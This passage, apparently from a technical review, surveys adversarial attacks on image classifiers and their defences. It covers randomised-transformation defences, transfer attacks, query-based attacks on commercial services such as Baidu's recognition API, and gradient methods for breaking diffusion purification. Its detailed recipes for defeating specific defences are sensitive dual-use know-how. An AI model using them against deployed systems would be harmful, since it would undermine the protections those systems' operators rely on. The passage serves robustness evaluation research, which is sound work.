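The long sequence therefore slowed the attack but didn't stop it. Tests of single groups of transformations support this. After 200 attack steps with 20 draws each, defences that used only one of blur, colour changes, edge detection or stylisation had 0% accuracy. Geometric changes kept 0.8%, lossy compression 3.6% and noise 8.4%. The full sequence kept about 60% after as many steps and draws, although that attack lacked the momentum used against the single groups. The full attack, given enough steps, reduced its accuracy to 6.34%, no better than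 noise alone.

The groups that resisted best also reduced clean accuracy the most, to 80.9% for noise and 83.6% for lossy compression. This fits the trade-off between tolerance and protection that Gao and colleagues described.

### Why AutoAttack did so badly

AutoAttack is a standard test for defences that don't use randomness. Sitawarin and colleagues added EOT with ten draws to AutoAttack and ran the combined attack on both of their tuned defences. The CIFAR-10 tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

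| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Basic EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

AutoAttack did poorly partly because, to save time, it stops altering an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. This makes sense for a fixed network, which will repeat the mistake, but a random network may have made the mistake by chance. Suppose an altered image fools the defence on 10% of predictions and the attack checks one prediction at each step. The attack will probably see a mistake within seven steps and stop, leaving an image that fails to fool the defence 90% of the time.

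Early stopping doesn't fully explain AutoAttack's poor result, because accuracy was still 77.3% when the team counted a single mistake at any point as a failure. The new attack did far better under the stricter, averaged count. A noisy loss may also weaken AutoAttack by making Auto-PGD shorten its steps or return to an earlier point at the wrong time.

AutoAttack has a separate mode for random defences, which uses 20 draws per step and only two of its attacks. This mode did even worse here, leaving averaged accuracy at 88.62%, barely below the clean accuracy. High accuracy against AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a random defence works.

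On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points more than basic EOT. The defence may be harder to break there, with half the budget and smaller images, or the new attack may have less of an advantage.

### Compared with adversarial training

The next table compares the tuned defence with adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The last row is for the random sequence combined with adversarial training.

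| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |
| Random sequence | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random sequence with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

The random sequence alone was clearly worse than adversarial training on both datasets. On Imagenette, TRADES's clean accuracy was less than two points below that of the random sequence, and its accuracy under attack was five times as high.

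Adding adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on Imagenette. The team generated the training images with only 50 steps of their attack, because more would have taken too much computing time. Fifty steps is five times the usual number, but far short of the thousand or more that the attack needs on Imagenette. In the earlier table, 50-step attacks without momentum left accuracy at 80% or more, so few of the training images may have been strong enough to be useful. Noisy gradients therefore also hinder the defender, because generating strong attacks for training takes so much computation.

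### How far the result applies to BaRT itself

The 6.34% figure is not a measurement of the original BaRT, because Sitawarin and colleagues had neither its code nor its weights. They used a ten-label dataset and 1,000 test images because they didn't have the resources for a thorough study on ImageNet. Their closest reconstruction of BaRT had 25.24% accuracy under the 40-step attack, and they didn't report testing it with the stronger attack.

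Their tuned defence also replaced some of BaRT's operations with smooth versions. Rounding, for example, became

round(x) + (x − round(x))³,

which turns 2.3 into 2.027 instead of 2 and has a slope of 0.27 there instead of zero. The defence used this version to classify images as well as to compute gradients, so the attacker never had to deal with real rounding. The original's non-differentiable steps could make an attack harder, although they added nothing in the 40-step test. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend using only differentiable transformations in future defences, so that others can test them reliably.

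The small number of labels probably makes the result more convincing. A non-targeted attack should be easier with 1,000 labels, because an image usually has more wrong labels similar to the correct one.

In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked a version of BaRT that kept the non-differentiable steps. They used EOT with momentum on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031.

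| Transformations per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 43.5% |

Longer sequences look much stronger in these results, but the attack was probably not the best available. According to its formula, it applies the gradient at the transformed image directly to the original, in effect using the identity function as the stand-in. In the Imagenette tests, this approach was considerably weaker than using exact gradients where they exist. Another table in the same paper lists an accuracy of only 23.2% for ten transformations.

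Rathbun and colleagues describe BaRT as one of the few defences that have withstood attacks designed for them, citing about 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That figure matches the 29.91% accuracy of the defence that Sitawarin and colleagues had tuned, not that of BaRT with its original settings. The claim also leaves out the Imagenette result from Sitawarin's team.

*DRIFT* reports tests of BaRT on ImageNet itself, apparently with five transformations, on four networks. The attacks used identity gradients, EOT and a budget of 4/255. Accuracy under PGD was between 5% and 11%, below the 16% BaRT's designers had reported. But clean accuracy on the ResNet was only 51%, compared with 65% in the original tests, so this version may not have had the same fine-tuning.

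### DRIFT: filters trained to make gradients disagree

A defender can try to slow an attack by deliberately making its gradients inconsistent. DRIFT places four small filters in front of an existing network and chooses one at random for each prediction. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image, and the network stays unchanged. DRIFT trains the filters to preserve the correct label, resist attacks built on the unprotected network, and give gradients that point in unrelated directions.

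They measure agreement between two filters by the squared cosine similarity of their gradients:

Γ = (gᵢ · gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖))².

It is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. The table shows the designers' results on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, using EOT with five draws per step and exact gradients through the filters.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
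|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7% | 53.8% | 50.1% |
| Inception v3 | 81.0% | 50.4% | 49.7% |
| DeiT-S | 82.4% | 48.2% | 48.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5% | 56.7% | 54.9% |

Accuracy stayed above 50% against both attacks on two networks, ResNet-v2 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Without the training for disagreement, accuracy under the same PGD attack was below 10% on all four networks.

However, the attack used only 200 gradients (40 steps with five draws each), compared with over 10,000 for the strongest attack on the tuned random sequence. On the vision transformer, the designers' own test with 20 draws per step lowered accuracy to 38.6%.

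An attacker also doesn't need to sample when there are only four filters. Running the image through all four gives the exact average gradient and takes as much computation as four random draws. If each filter is equally likely, five random draws miss at least one about 77% of the time. Twenty draws miss at least one only about 1% of the time, which may partly explain why using twenty worked so much better. The published tests don't include an attack that uses all four filters at every step.

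The theory behind DRIFT has a similar gap. Its main theorem bounds how well a perturbation built on one filter can transfer to the others, but doesn't cover a perturbation built on all of them. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another. A small step along their average still raises the loss for every filter, half as fast as the best step for that filter alone. To block the attacker completely, the gradients would have to oppose one another, so that raising one loss lowered another. But the squared similarity penalises opposing gradients as heavily as matching ones.

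Attacks built on a single filter also transferred substantially to the others. On Inception v3, they left accuracy between 42.5% and 64.2%, compared with 81.0% on clean images.

DRIFT's accuracy was higher in an additional test with BPDA, such as 60.2% instead of 53.8% on ResNet-v2 under PGD. BPDA replaced the filters' exact gradients with that of the identity function. Because the filters are differentiable, this only gives the attacker worse information, so the test is no harder than one with the exact gradients.

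They also checked that the gradients were neither missing nor extremely small, and that the loss changed smoothly along two random directions. These checks make some kinds of obscured gradient less likely, but they don't show whether a longer attack would succeed. Smoothness along random directions is weak evidence about the rare directions an attacker looks for.

The test set may also have been small. Many of the published percentages match whole numbers of images out of 189, such as 84.66% for 160 images. If the test set had 189 images, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

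No independent test of DRIFT appears to have been published. An earlier defence that chose at random between two networks gives reason for caution. It looked much more robust than a single adversarially trained network under adaptive PGD on CIFAR-10, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports that it was less robust than the single network under an attack designed for such ensembles.

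## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

The attacks on BaRT and the other random defences used the defended network's gradients. An attacker who can't inspect the network can instead build a perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and try it on the target. The attack transfers if the perturbation also fools the target. Attacks often transfer because networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between labels. But the boundaries differ in detail, so a perturbation that depends on a quirk of the surrogate will fail on the target.

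The attacker's problem resembles the one with printed photographs, where perturbations that depended on exact pixel values stopped working when photographed. The remedy is also similar, in that attackers transform the image during the search so that the perturbation can't fit the surrogate too closely. They do this even if the target doesn't transform its inputs.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a large test of transfer at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), the same competition in which random resizing came second among the defences. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe the rules. Each team submitted a program. The 91 non-targeted attacks received images in batches of 100, with a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 drawn at random for each batch, and had 500 seconds per batch. They couldn't query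 the defences. The organisers then ran the defences on all the attacked images, using 5,000 pictures that the teams had never seen. An attack a had the score

(1 / (|D| · N)) Σ [d(a(xₖ)) ≠ yₖ], summed over every defence d in D and every image k.

N is the number of images, and the bracket is 1 if the defence gives a wrong label and 0 otherwise. After the competition, the organisers also computed each attack's success rate against the defence that resisted it best.

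| Non-targeted attack | Average over all defences | Against its hardest defence |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Second place | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Third place | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| FGSM, for comparison | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The top two attacks had almost the same average score, but the second's lowest score against any defence was two and a half times the first's. Average and worst-case results differed even more among the defences. The winning defence classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly overall, but only 11.8% under the attack most effective against it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. Targeted attacks transferred far less. The best averaged 40.2%, and every one scored zero against at least one defence.

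The attackers knew more about their targets than the rules suggest. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won the following year's contest, explain in *CAAD 2018* that the 2017 winners chose surrogates mainly by guessing which networks the defenders would use. Many defences were built on the same few publicly released networks, so part of the 78.2% comes from attacks on models the attackers effectively had.

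### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe the winning attack. It adds a running total of past gradients to the basic iterative method:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), with α = ε/T.

T is the number of steps, usually ten. Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives every step's gradient the same weight, whatever its size. Dong and colleagues found that the attack transferred best with μ near 1, where it adds up all the gradients so far without discounting earlier ones.

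Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is 3, −1, 2 and −1 over four steps. The basic method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the pixel moves up every time and ends ε higher.

The next table gives success rates for perturbations built on Inception v3 with a budget of 16. All seven networks in the test classified the 1,000 original images correctly, so the attack caused every error. Each of the last two columns is an average over three networks.

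| Attack | The surrogate itself | Undefended networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 26.6% | 9.0% |
| Basic iterative | 100% | 19.6% | 6.0% |
| Momentum | 100% | 44.1% | 12.7% |

As the number of steps increased, the basic method transferred less well, while the momentum attack kept its success rate. Dong and colleagues suggest that each network has odd regions near an image that other networks don't share, and that a steadier direction carries the search past them. Their other, simpler explanation, which the four-step example illustrates, is that steadier steps produce a larger total change within the same budget.

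Their additional tests with a limit on Euclidean length don't settle the question. Each step had a fixed length, and these lengths added up to the limit, so only a straight path would reach it. The basic method's path winds more, so it would again end closer to the original image.

### Several surrogates at once

The winning entry attacked eight networks together by averaging their raw scores and computing one loss from the result. Dong and colleagues compared this with averaging the probabilities or the losses. They built perturbations on three undefended networks and tested them on a fourth, leaving out each network in turn. The success rate was 78.8% when averaging raw scores, 75.4% when averaging probabilities and 72.6% when averaging losses. This is probably because, with separate losses, the networks that are already wrong can dominate the gradient, as random copies of an image did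 in the attack on BaRT-like defences.

Adversarially trained networks remained harder to fool. The momentum attack succeeded on only 33.7% of images on average, even with six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained in a similar way.

Dong and colleagues compare building a perturbation to training a model. The surrogates are the training data, the unseen network is the test, and more varied training data should help. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, took the comparison further by borrowing a method for reducing noise in training. They had found that the gradients of different surrogates point in very different directions. At each step, their attack computes the average gradient ḡ at the current image x, then makes 16 small trial moves. Each trial move uses one randomly chosen surrogate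 k and the corrected gradient

∇Lₖ(x̃) − (∇Lₖ(x) − ḡ),

where x̃ is the current trial image. The bracket measures how far surrogate k differs from the average at x, and subtracting it removes most of that surrogate's peculiarity as long as x̃ stays close to x. With momentum and four undefended surrogates, this raised the average success rate on three adversarially trained networks from 44.0% to 54.2%. It took nine times as many gradients, but using extra gradients for more steps of the ordinary attack actually reduced transfer.

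An attacker can also do most of the computation in advance by training a network to produce perturbations. The fourth-placed team in 2017 did this, and every classifier the team tested labelled the perturbed images "jigsaw puzzle", whatever the original pictures showed. Sharma and colleagues reused that network in 2018, when the budget was 32 and the time limit much tighter, and doubled its perturbations. In their tests, it fooled the two best defences of 2017 on at least 99.9% of images, compared with about 70% for the momentum attack, which had time for only seven steps. On an undefended network that neither attack had used as a surrogate, the rates were 100% and 92.9%.

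Sharma and colleagues tried a defence that kept only the top two bits of each pixel value, which they expected to remove a change of 32. The trained network's perturbations still succeeded 98.0% of the time. Keeping two bits leaves levels 64 apart, so a change of 32 can still move a pixel to a different level, as it does from 40 to 72.

### Four ways to transform the image

Most later transfer attacks keep the momentum rule and change the gradient that goes into it. The four best-known versions are:

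| Method | Gradient at each step |
|---|---|
| Diverse inputs (DIM) | ∇L(R(x), y) |
| Translation-invariant (TIM) | W ∗ ∇L(x, y) |
| Scale-invariant (SIM) | Average of ∇L(x/2ⁱ, y) for i = 0 to 4 |
| Admix | Average of ∇L((x + 0.2x′)/2ⁱ, y) over i and several images x′ |

In DIM, R randomly resizes and pads the image with probability 0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Xie and colleagues also used this operation as a defence. The attacker draws a new R at every step, so DIM amounts to EOT with one draw per step.

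TIM approximates the average gradient over copies of the image shifted by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so the approximation treats the gradient at the network's input as nearly unchanged by a small shift. The chain rule moves each copy's gradient back by the size of its shift. The average is then a weighted sum of shifted copies of a single gradient, which is the same as blurring that gradient. W is the blurring filter, typically 7 by 7 pixels, and ∗ stands for convolution. Blurring the gradient makes neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, and such changes also survive blurring and denoising better.

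SIM scales the image's pixel values, not its size. Its five copies have 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of the original brightness. Admix adds a faint copy of a picture from another category and keeps the original label, so the perturbation has to work despite some irrelevant content. With three added pictures and five levels of brightness, Admix needs 15 gradients per step, compared with five for SIM and one each for DIM and TIM.

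### Learning which combination to use

These methods treat every image in the same way. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* describes a system, the Adaptive Image Transformation Learner, that picks a combination for each image. During training, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sequence of operations, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness.
2. Run the momentum attack with that sequence applied at every step, and measure how many of several other networks the result fools.
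3. Encode the sequence as a list of numbers, and train a small network to predict the success rate from that list and the image's features.
4. Train a decoder to turn the list of numbers back into the sequence.

To attack a new image, the system starts from a random sequence, adjusts that sequence's numerical code to raise the predicted success rate, and decodes the result into operations. Working with the code lets the system use a gradient, which the sequence itself lacks. The table of weights served the same purpose for the six-operation chain. The system chooses the sequence only once, before the attack's first step, so this adds little time.

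The paper reports that, against eleven defences, its system improved on a combination of earlier methods by an average of 15.88% with one surrogate and 5.87% with several. The one-surrogate comparison may favour the system, because it had already learned from its attacks on the other networks in the second step. The paper also reports that scaling helped most and that geometric operations helped more than colour changes.

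### Whether longer combinations help

In tests by Xiong and colleagues, combining more input transformations, up to three, helped the attack considerably. The table shows their ordinary attack, without the correction for differences between surrogates, at a perturbation budget of 16. They used four undefended surrogate models, or the other three when the target was one of the four.

| Transformations in the attack | Unseen undefended network | Three adversarially trained networks | Nine other defences |
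|---|---|---|---|
| None, momentum only | 84.1% | 44.0% | 48.8% |
| TIM | 86.0% | 67.1% | 64.2% |
| TIM and DIM | 93.3% | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| TIM, DIM and SIM | 97.1% | 94.4% | 89.8% |

The transformations made much more difference against defended networks, partly because there was little room for improvement against undefended ones. The attack in the last row also used five times as many gradients as the one above it, and the operations were added in only one order, so the test doesn't show how much each contributes by itself.

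Adding more or stronger transformations eventually stops helping the attack. If the surrogate no longer recognises the transformed image, its gradient has little to do with the object in the picture. The gains can shrink before that point, as they did when Wu and colleagues added their learned transformation to several fixed ones.

### A comparison from 2025

Defended networks are still hard to fool with a single surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared six attack methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ten steps with momentum and a perturbation budget of 16. The targets were three adversarially trained networks, the three best defences from the 2017 competition and one other defence.

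A new method, the segmented Gaussian pyramid, blurs the image and then makes three smaller versions by keeping every other row, every other column, or both. It repeats this on the smallest of the three, giving seven images including the original. The attack enlarges the six smaller ones to full size and averages the gradients of all seven.

| Method, built on Inception v3 | Average success on seven defended models |
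|---|---|
| DIM | 13.0% |
| TIM | 17.0% |
| SIM | 22.9% |
| Admix | 28.5% |
| Changes to the image's frequencies | 29.1% |
| Segmented Gaussian pyramid | 32.8% |

The new method's lead over DIM and TIM is partly due to computation, since it uses seven gradients per step and they use one. Its lead over the stronger methods was smaller and depended on the surrogate. With Inception v4, it beat Admix only narrowly, 41.1% to 39.9%. TIM's largest advantage over DIM came against the 2017 winner, which removes noise from the image before classifying it. TIM fooled it on 16.9% of images and DIM on 6.9%, which is consistent with TIM's blurring of the gradient helping a perturbation survive denoising.

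Combining methods helped here too. The pyramid with DIM reached 46.0%, well above either method alone.

All these averages except the last are below the 44.1% success rate that Dong and colleagues measured in 2017 for a momentum attack without transformations on undefended networks, using the same surrogate, budget and number of steps. The best single method of 2025 therefore fooled defended networks less often than that earlier attack fooled undefended ones.

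A defence can resist most transferred attacks without being robust. The new method fooled the random resizing defence on only 25.3% of images, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already broken a version of that defence completely by using its gradients. At least six of the seven defences date from 2017 or 2018, so the comparison is better evidence of progress in attacks than of the strength of current defences.

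### Commercial services

An attacker targeting a commercial service also doesn't know how it resizes, crops or compresses an image before its network receives it. Multimodal models may also cut a large image into tiles. They answer questions about an image in words instead of returning one label from a fixed list, so a tester has to decide which answers count as wrong. Describing a cat as an "animal", for example, could count as a successful attack or a failed one. A model may also describe an unaltered image badly. A non-targeted success rate therefore means little without a rule for ambiguous answers and a comparison with the model's answers on the original images.

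In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their non-targeted attack on research models and on Baidu's commercial cloud image recognition service. They report that it outperformed the earlier attacks they compared it with in both cases.

Their attack looks for adversarial images that still work after small further changes. It penalises both the largest loss of effect within a small distance of the image and the steepest slope there. It uses both because a region can look flat at the points an attack samples and still have a sharp drop nearby. They call this deceptive flatness. They prove that the two penalties limit how much the attack can weaken within that distance on the surrogate. How far this carries over to an unseen service depends on how closely its network resembles the surrogate, which the attacker can't check in advance.

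### Attacks that use only queries

If the service returns scores, the attacker can do without a surrogate. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe two common approaches. One estimates the gradient by adding a small random pattern u to the image and measuring how the margin J changes:

g = [J(x + μu) − J(x)] / μ · u.

Here μ is the size of the trial change. A single estimate is poor, so the attack averages many, such as 60 per step on ImageNet. The other approach is random search, which tries a change and keeps it only if the margin falls. The Square attack, which searches with square patches of colour, fooled an undefended ImageNet network on every test image after an average of 74 queries, with a budget of 12.75 out of 255.

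Attacks are harder when the model returns only a label. The attacker usually starts with a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. This can take thousands of queries. *Guessing Smart* (2018) reports that in a 2018 contest where queries returned only labels, most of the winning attackers still relied on transfer from large groups of adversarially trained surrogates.

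Random changes to the input disrupt both kinds of score-based attack, because they compare two answers that each contain a random error. Suppose a trial change really lowers the margin by 0.01, and each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The error in the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.028, nearly three times the real change. If the errors are roughly normal, the attacker judges the change correctly only 64% of the time. Averaging ten answers for each image raises this to 87%, but takes ten times as many queries.

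### What averaging repeated queries achieves

Dashtbani and colleagues tested this kind of averaging with the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 network. They compared defences that add random noise to the input with their own defence, random logit scaling, which multiplies all the raw scores by a random positive number. This doesn't change which label scores highest, so accuracy stays the same, but the reported probabilities vary randomly. If the top two labels have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a multiplier of 0.5 changes the first to 55% and a multiplier of 5 changes it to 88%.

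The table shows the attack's success rate after at most 1,000 steps.

| Defence | One answer per step | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, level 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, level 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Scores multiplied by 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Scores multiplied by 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Averaging ten answers made the input noise considerably less effective, but that attack could also use ten times as many queries. In another of their tests, with a limit of 10,000 queries per attack, the ordinary Square attack without averaging succeeded 89.8% of the time against the weaker noise, compared with 82.7% for an attack that averaged ten answers. Much of the gain in the table may therefore come from the extra queries, which fits what Gao and colleagues found for gradients.

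More averaging eventually helped, raising success against the weaker noise to 97.0% with 25 answers per step. With 100 answers per step, success fell to 83.7%, probably because a limit of 10,000 queries then allows only about 100 steps.

Random scaling held up better, with success rates of 72% to 74% even when the attack averaged 100 answers. But another attack may work better than averaging against this defence. Dashtbani and colleagues themselves raised the Square attack's success rate against a rival defence from 45.8% to 81.4% by reversing the direction of the search whenever it stopped making progress. That defence alters the scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a wave.

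Random scaling has a comparable weakness. In their threat model, the attacker receives the scaled raw scores. If the true scores are 5, 4 and 1, the gap between the first two is a quarter of the gap between the first and third. Multiplying all three by ten gives 50, 40 and 10, and the ratio is still a quarter. Croce and Hein's variant of the margin loss uses this ratio, so an attacker who adopted it would get the same value for a given input whatever multiplier the defence drew. The averaging attack doesn't use it, so the success rates in the table probably understate what an informed attacker could achieve. Random scaling also never changes the label, so it offers no protection against perturbations that transfer from a surrogate.

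## Diffusion purification: a chain of denoising steps before the classifier

A defender can also rebuild the whole image before classifying it. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed using a diffusion model for this, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images step by step. Their defence, DiffPure, covers the perturbation with random noise, then removes the noise in many small steps to reconstruct the image. In their tests it was more robust than the best adversarially trained networks, but later tests with better gradients measured much lower accuracy.

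### How DiffPure rebuilds an image

DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked image x′:

x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n.

Here n is a list of random values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The defender chooses the noise level t* between 0 and 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. DiffPure then works back from t* to 0. A reverse step of size h adds this to the image:

½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)]h + √(β(t)h) · new noise.

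The diffusion model computes s(x, t), an estimate of the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and β(t) sets the amount of noise for the step.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against per-pixel perturbations, which means up to 100 reverse steps on the common 1,000-step schedule. Each step acts on the previous step's output and draws new noise, so DiffPure is a long sequence of random transformations. Unlike BaRT, it repeats one kind of operation in a fixed order.

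### How much noise to add

More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image. When Nie and colleagues raised t* from 0.075 to 0.1, accuracy under a BPDA attack rose from 77.4% to 81.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.0%.

They prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. They also bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

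‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γC₂,

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t*. The last two terms are zero when the defence adds no noise and grow as it adds more, which reflects the loss of content. But the first term is the full size of the perturbation at every noise level, so the bound doesn't show that purification removes it.

Adding noise brings attacked images closer to the clean distribution, but the defence still relies on the diffusion model to remove the perturbation's overall pattern along with the noise. At t* = 0.1, √α is about 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063 on this scale, so the perturbation shifts each value by less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, which is small enough for the noise to hide. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072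 values. If the perturbation uses the full budget on all of them, the shift along its own direction is √3,072, or about 55, times larger. This is roughly ten standard deviations, which is too large for the noise to hide.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, using 20 random draws per step and 512 images from each dataset. The last column shows the best adversarially trained network in their comparison that used the same type of classifier and no extra training data.

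| Dataset and classifier | Budget | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 73.6% | 43.2% | 35.5% |

DiffPure also works with an existing classifier and requires no advance knowledge of the attack. Against small spatial distortions of CIFAR-10 images, a network trained on per-pixel perturbations kept 4.8% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 55.0%.

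The new noise in each reverse step seemed to matter a great deal. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% with this noise and 39.9% without it. Nie and colleagues attributed the difference to randomness protecting the classifier, but the randomness may mainly have weakened their attack.

### Gradients through a hundred steps

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image, so they have to backpropagate through the classifier and every denoising step. Backpropagation normally requires storing the intermediate values from the forward pass. Each denoising step runs a large network, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reached the limit of 40 gigabytes at 20 steps, even with CIFAR-10's small images. Attackers have four main ways around this.

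- **BPDA** uses the identity function as a stand-in for the whole chain.
- **The adjoint method** stores only the final image. It retraces the chain from there and computes the gradient along the way, so the memory stays constant.
- **A surrogate process** removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, such as five, and computes the gradient through those.
- **Checkpointing** stores the image after each step but none of the network's internal values. On the way back, it reruns one step at a time to recover them.

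Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method. Its gradient is exact in theory, but the path it retraces can differ from the original. Suppose a step subtracts half of a value, taking it from 1 to 0.5. To retrace the step, the method adds back half of 0.5 and arrives at 0.75 instead of 1. It then computes the next slope at the wrong point. Smaller steps reduce this error, but it can build up over a long chain.

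Checkpointing avoids the error by storing the actual images. For CIFAR-10, 100 images take up only about 1.2 megabytes. Checkpointing requires more computation, however, because every denoising step runs twice. A 200-step attack with 20 draws per step needs 4,000 gradients for one image, and each gradient may pass through 100 denoising steps.

### Lee and Kim: better gradients and a different attack

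Lee and Kim compared the adjoint method with a surrogate process on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Their PGD attack took 200 steps, with 20 draws per step. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy with WideResNet-28-10. The first row gives the original result from Nie and colleagues.

| Attack | Adjoint gradients | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.6% | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT | 74.4% | 46.8% |

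Together, switching from AutoAttack to PGD and using better gradients lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. Better gradients alone lowered it by only seven points under AutoAttack, and switching to PGD didn't help while the gradients were poor. AutoAttack had also done badly against the random sequences of transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

BPDA was the weakest attack, leaving DiffPure with 81.5% accuracy. It had worked well against JPEG compression because compression changes an image very little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly.

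Weak attacks can also make a harmful part of a defence look harmless. GDMP, another diffusion defence, guides each reverse step to keep the result similar to the input. Accuracy under BPDA was 74–76% with or without guidance. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with guidance based on one similarity measure and 6.9% with guidance based on another. Guidance probably lowers accuracy because the input includes the perturbation, which guidance then helps preserve.

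In the new results, adversarial training did better than diffusion purification on CIFAR-10, reversing the earlier comparison. Under PGD, the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept 66.0% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure and 55.8% for a new defence by Lee and Kim that purifies each image eight times. On ImageNet, DiffPure kept 38.7%, about the same as the best adversarially trained network, and the new defence kept 42.2%. The ImageNet figures are less certain because the attack took only 20 steps.

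Under the stronger attack, DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers less robust, although Nie and colleagues had found the opposite. One such classifier had 69.0% accuracy alone and 58.2% with DiffPure.

DiffPure was more robust to perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. Lee and Kim measured 79.5% accuracy, close to the 78.6% Nie and colleagues had reported.

*ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing to compute the gradient of the full chain. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.3% accuracy for the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier on CIFAR-10, and Lee and Kim had reported 51.1%. Attacking with the full gradient lowered accuracy to 45.8%. Most of the drop therefore came from replacing the adjoint method and AutoAttack, and the surrogate was a fairly good approximation.

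### DiffHammer: choosing which purifications to attack

Even exact gradients can conflict from one draw to the next. As in the earlier swap example, following their average may then lead to a compromise that works on few purifications or none. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, call this a gradient dilemma. Their attack concentrates on the largest group of purifications that one perturbation can fool:

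1. Purify the current image ten times. For each result, compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the purified image, which requires going back only through the classifier.
2. Estimate a change that would fool the classifier on as many of the ten as possible. Give each purification a weight according to how likely it is to fail under that change.
3. Average the ten gradients with these weights, and pass the average back through the denoising chain of one representative purification.
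4. Take an attack step and repeat.

Passing only one gradient through the chain cuts the time by about 90%. In a separate test, using all ten chains lowered DiffPure's accuracy by a further 3.5 percentage points, while skipping the chain raised it by 27 points.

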